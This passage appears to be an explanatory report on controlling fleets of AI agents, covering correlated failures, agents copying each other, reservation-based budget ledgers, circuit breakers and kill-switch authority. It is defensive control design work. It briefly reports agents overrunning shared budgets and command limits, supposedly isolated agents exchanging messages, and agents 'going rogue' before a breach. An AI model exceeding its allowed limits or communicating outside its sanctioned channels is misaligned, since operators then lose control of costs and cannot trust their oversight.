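Agents may also copy each other without being compromised. For example, purchasing agents might buy more when they see others buying. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding to each agent's harm a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm. Each response causes further responses, so the fleet's average harm grows by a factor of

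1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.6, the factor is 2.5, and the expected shortfall in the example rises from 0.75 to about 1.88.

If λ is constant and there is no common shock, a large fleet of agents that copy each other does more harm on average, but about the same amount every time.

The result changes if agents copy each other more in bad times. Suppose λ is 0.1 normally and 0.6 in the worst 3% of periods, while every agent runs on a different model and no shock hits them all. The average harm per agent is then 0.167 in normal periods and 0.375 in bad ones. The expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with an overall average of 0.173, and a larger fleet doesn't reduce it. Using different models doesn't help either, because the agents are still connected through their responses to each other.

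Nobody has shown that AI agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. Some models copied others more when told to maximise profit, so the company that writes the instructions partly determines the size of λ.

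### What splitting the fleet achieves

Dividing a fleet into groups with no links between them confines an outbreak to the group where it starts. With a branching ratio of 2 and 16 equal groups, the largest outbreak from one agent covers 5% of the fleet instead of 80%. An attacker who gets into all 16 groups still reaches 80%. The division also has to block messages between groups. Otherwise, if messages alone have a branching ratio above 1, an outbreak can spread across the whole fleet however many groups there are.

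Splitting into groups also reduces the effect of copying, but slowly. In the example with no common shock, the gap between the expected shortfall and the average falls from 0.12 to 0.023 with 16 groups and to 0.011 with 64. Even this slow improvement requires the groups' bad times to be independent, and a market crash would affect all the groups at once.

Splitting a fleet of agents helps against a common shock if it limits how many agents are exposed. A company can do this by giving a model update to a tenth of its agents first. In an example of irreversible harm from Nagaraj and Lee, the expected shortfall is 0.304 if the whole fleet is exposed and would be 0.039 if a tenth were. Updating in stages works only if the fault shows up in the first group before the others get the update.

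For irreversible harm, they also prove that detecting a failure afterwards doesn't lower the expected shortfall. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that all the agents act at once, so any warning comes too late. In a real fleet that acts over several hours, the company might notice the first ten failures in time to stop the rest.

These results are theorems about a simplified model, and the numbers are invented. Nagaraj and Lee say a company's entire history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none, which makes p the hardest number to estimate. Records of total harm also can't separate common causes, spread and copying, because all three make agents fail together. The model is more useful for showing which controls act on which kind of failure than for predicting losses.

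Episodes that developers assume are separate may not be. In the July 2026 test at OpenAI that METR investigated, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. A risk estimate that treated those runs as independent would have been wrong.

### Ten units left and a thousand agents

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no general method can predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program, and that agents proven safe alone can be unsafe as a group. A company can enforce a fleet budget without making that prediction. It needs an upper limit on how much of the budget each action can use and a running total across all agents, like the one in a privacy ledger.

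The running total fails to enforce the limit if agents check it and charge it in separate steps, as the two data centres did with the refund budget. With many agents, the overrun can be far larger. Suppose a fleet has ten units left and a thousand agents each try to spend one. If they all read the balance before any of them is charged, the fleet spends 1,000 units.

An agent may wait seconds or minutes for its model to answer, so a long time can pass between checking the budget and recording the spending. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns by AI agents, describes how several agents can pass the same check before any of them records its spending.

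Showing agents how much of a shared limit remains isn't enough to keep them within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested teams of three agents that could run 20 commands in total. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs when they couldn't see a live count, and in four out of five when they could. When the software running the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. Five runs are very few, but an agent that checks only its own use can't protect a shared limit.

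A ledger can close the gap by making agents reserve their share first:

1. An agent proposes an action, and a trusted program sets the highest amount that the action could cost.
2. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that the amount spent, the amount reserved and the new charge together stay within the budget. If they do, it reserves the new charge.
3. The agent acts only if it has a reservation.
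4. When the cost is known, the ledger records it as spent and releases the rest of the reservation.
5. When nothing is left, the ledger refuses every new request.

With ten units left, the first ten agents get reservations and the ledger refuses the other 990.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated such a ledger for 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company limits its exposure, the money it couldn't recover, to $250,000 a day. An alert about rising prices prompts every agent to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents the factor was 48, because the company's limit stayed the same as the fleet grew. With the ledger, no run exceeded the limit.

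Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once its losses reach the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when they were reported to the breaker immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when they were reported 50 time steps late. A reservation avoids this problem because the ledger counts the cost before the action.

But the ledger blocked a lot of useful work. It counted 52% of each purchase's price against the limit, a share that 95% of losses stay below, but the average loss was only 25% of the price. Actual losses therefore came to about half of the limit, and the ledger approved only 14% of the purchases in the rush.

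Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Mohammadi's ledger handled a few hundred thousand reservations a second, far more than the roughly 12,000 a second needed for a billion a day. But his test ran on one machine and kept everything in memory. A real ledger would also have to save each entry and keep several data centres in sync.

### Charging for an uncertain cost

The ledger limits the sum of the charges, so it limits real losses only if the charges are right. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and the budget is $10,000. The table compares four ways of setting the charge:

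| What the ledger charges | Charge per action | Actions allowed | Loss if they all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $200 | 50 | $50,000 |
| Average loss | $10 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| Value at risk at 95% | $0 | No limit | No limit |

Mohammadi's ledger charges the value at risk, which works in his simulation because every purchase loses something. But the charge for a harm with a 1% chance would be zero, so the ledger would never block it. Charging the average loss is also weak, because even if the thousand actions are independent, there is a 42% chance that they lose more than $10,000.

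Expected shortfall is a good compromise because the expected shortfall of a sum is never larger than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, however the losses depend on each other. Nagaraj and Lee use this property in their proofs. So if the charges for a fixed list of actions add up to at most $10,000, the fleet's average loss in the worst 5% of cases is also at most $10,000. The 50 actions in the table reach this limit exactly when they all fail together, since 1% of $50,000 divided by 5% is $10,000. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that choose later actions after seeing how earlier ones turned out, which need a stricter rule.

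Someone still has to know that the chance is 1%. Mohammadi says the central open problem is deciding how much each action should count against the limit, especially when one event makes many losses more likely at once. He suggests that the trusted program, never the agent, should classify each action and count any it doesn't recognise at the highest amount that could apply. In his simulation, this kept an attacker from getting around the limit by splitting one large transfer into many small ones.

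### Harm that appears later

Suppose an agent with a $500 budget sends a $500 payment and no confirmation arrives. If the ledger cancels its reservation of that $500 after a minute, the agent may pay again, and it will have spent $1,000 if both payments go through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the reservation until the outcome is known, even if computers crash or lose contact with each other. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the full reservation if the outcome stays unclear and no better measurement is available.

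Keeping reservations open works for payments that settle in a day, but reservations for slow harms would use up the budget. If each action reserves w dollars for D days, a budget of B dollars allows at most B/(w × D) actions a day. With a budget of $10,000, reservations of $10 and harms that take 90 days to appear, the limit is 11 actions a day. For robot software that might injure somebody ten years later, the limit would be about two actions a week.

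For such harms, the operator has to charge an estimate when the action happens and correct it as evidence arrives. If bad advice turns out to cost $30 a case instead of $10, the operator should triple the charge for every past case as well as new ones. The correction may show that the fleet passed its cap months ago, in which case stopping the fleet prevents further harm but can't bring the total back under the cap.

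### How published systems compare

Each agent can get a fixed part of the budget, as the two data centres did with their $5,000 each, instead of drawing on a shared balance. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a coordinator divides the budget, typically holds back 10% to 15%, and returns finished agents' unused shares to a common pool. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, subtracts from an agent's budget whatever that agent passes to a helper. Fixed shares prevent two agents from spending the same unit. But a thousand agents with ten units between them would get a hundredth of a unit each, too little for any of them to do anything. Fixed shares suit a few agents with predictable needs, but a shared ledger is better when many agents each need a lot occasionally.

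Both designs depend on correct code. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give a helper −$50 and end up with $150. The developers have since fixed this.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared checkpoint that inspects each action just before it takes effect and keeps a record of what happened earlier in the session. In the paper's example, one agent reads payroll data, another puts it into a budget report, and a third sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but the checkpoint can detect the payroll figures in the outgoing message. On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, it caught 97% of the unsafe actions and interfered with 2% of the safe ones.

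This checkpoint's memory covers only one session, so it can't limit what a fleet does in a year. A ledger can, but it won't catch the payroll leak unless somebody has decided how much such a leak counts against the budget. A company could run both at the same point, since each has to act just before the agent's action takes effect. Both miss any action that bypasses that point, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a company has to block other routes by limiting what its agents can reach.

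### Who may stop everything

Reaching the cap should stop new actions automatically, since this requires no judgment. The budget already covers agents that hold reservations, so they can finish without leaving payments or repairs half done. If a manager decides a further action is worth the risk, Mohammadi proposes recording it under a separate allowance instead of raising the cap. The company can then see how much risk it chose to take and how much got past its controls.

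A suspected common cause is harder to handle because the fleet may be far below its cap when somebody first notices the problem. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI plans to escalate incidents faster and pause some activity if it can't resolve an alert quickly. That is a sensible default, because losing an hour of work usually does less harm than letting a fault spread through the fleet for an hour.

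Letting many people stop the fleet makes a quick response more likely, but it causes false alarms. If a thousand employees can each stop it, and each does so by mistake once every three years, the fleet will stop about once a day. A company could let all of them block new reservations for a few minutes while a small team on call decides whether to stop for longer. Only that team should be able to restart the agents, and the agents should have no access to the controls.

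An attacker could also stop the fleet by using up its budget. Separate caps for each department limit the damage, so a flood of fake refund requests stops the refund agents but not the ones that order medicines.

When many companies use the same model, only its developer can stop all of the agents at once. A company that finds a fault can stop its own agents and warn the developer, who may have to decide within minutes whether to withdraw the model, without a record that covers every customer. Withdrawal would also be a common cause of failure, because every hospital, bank and warehouse that relies on the model would lose it at the same moment. Customers with critical services therefore need a way to work without the model, and they should test that fallback before the developer has to withdraw it.
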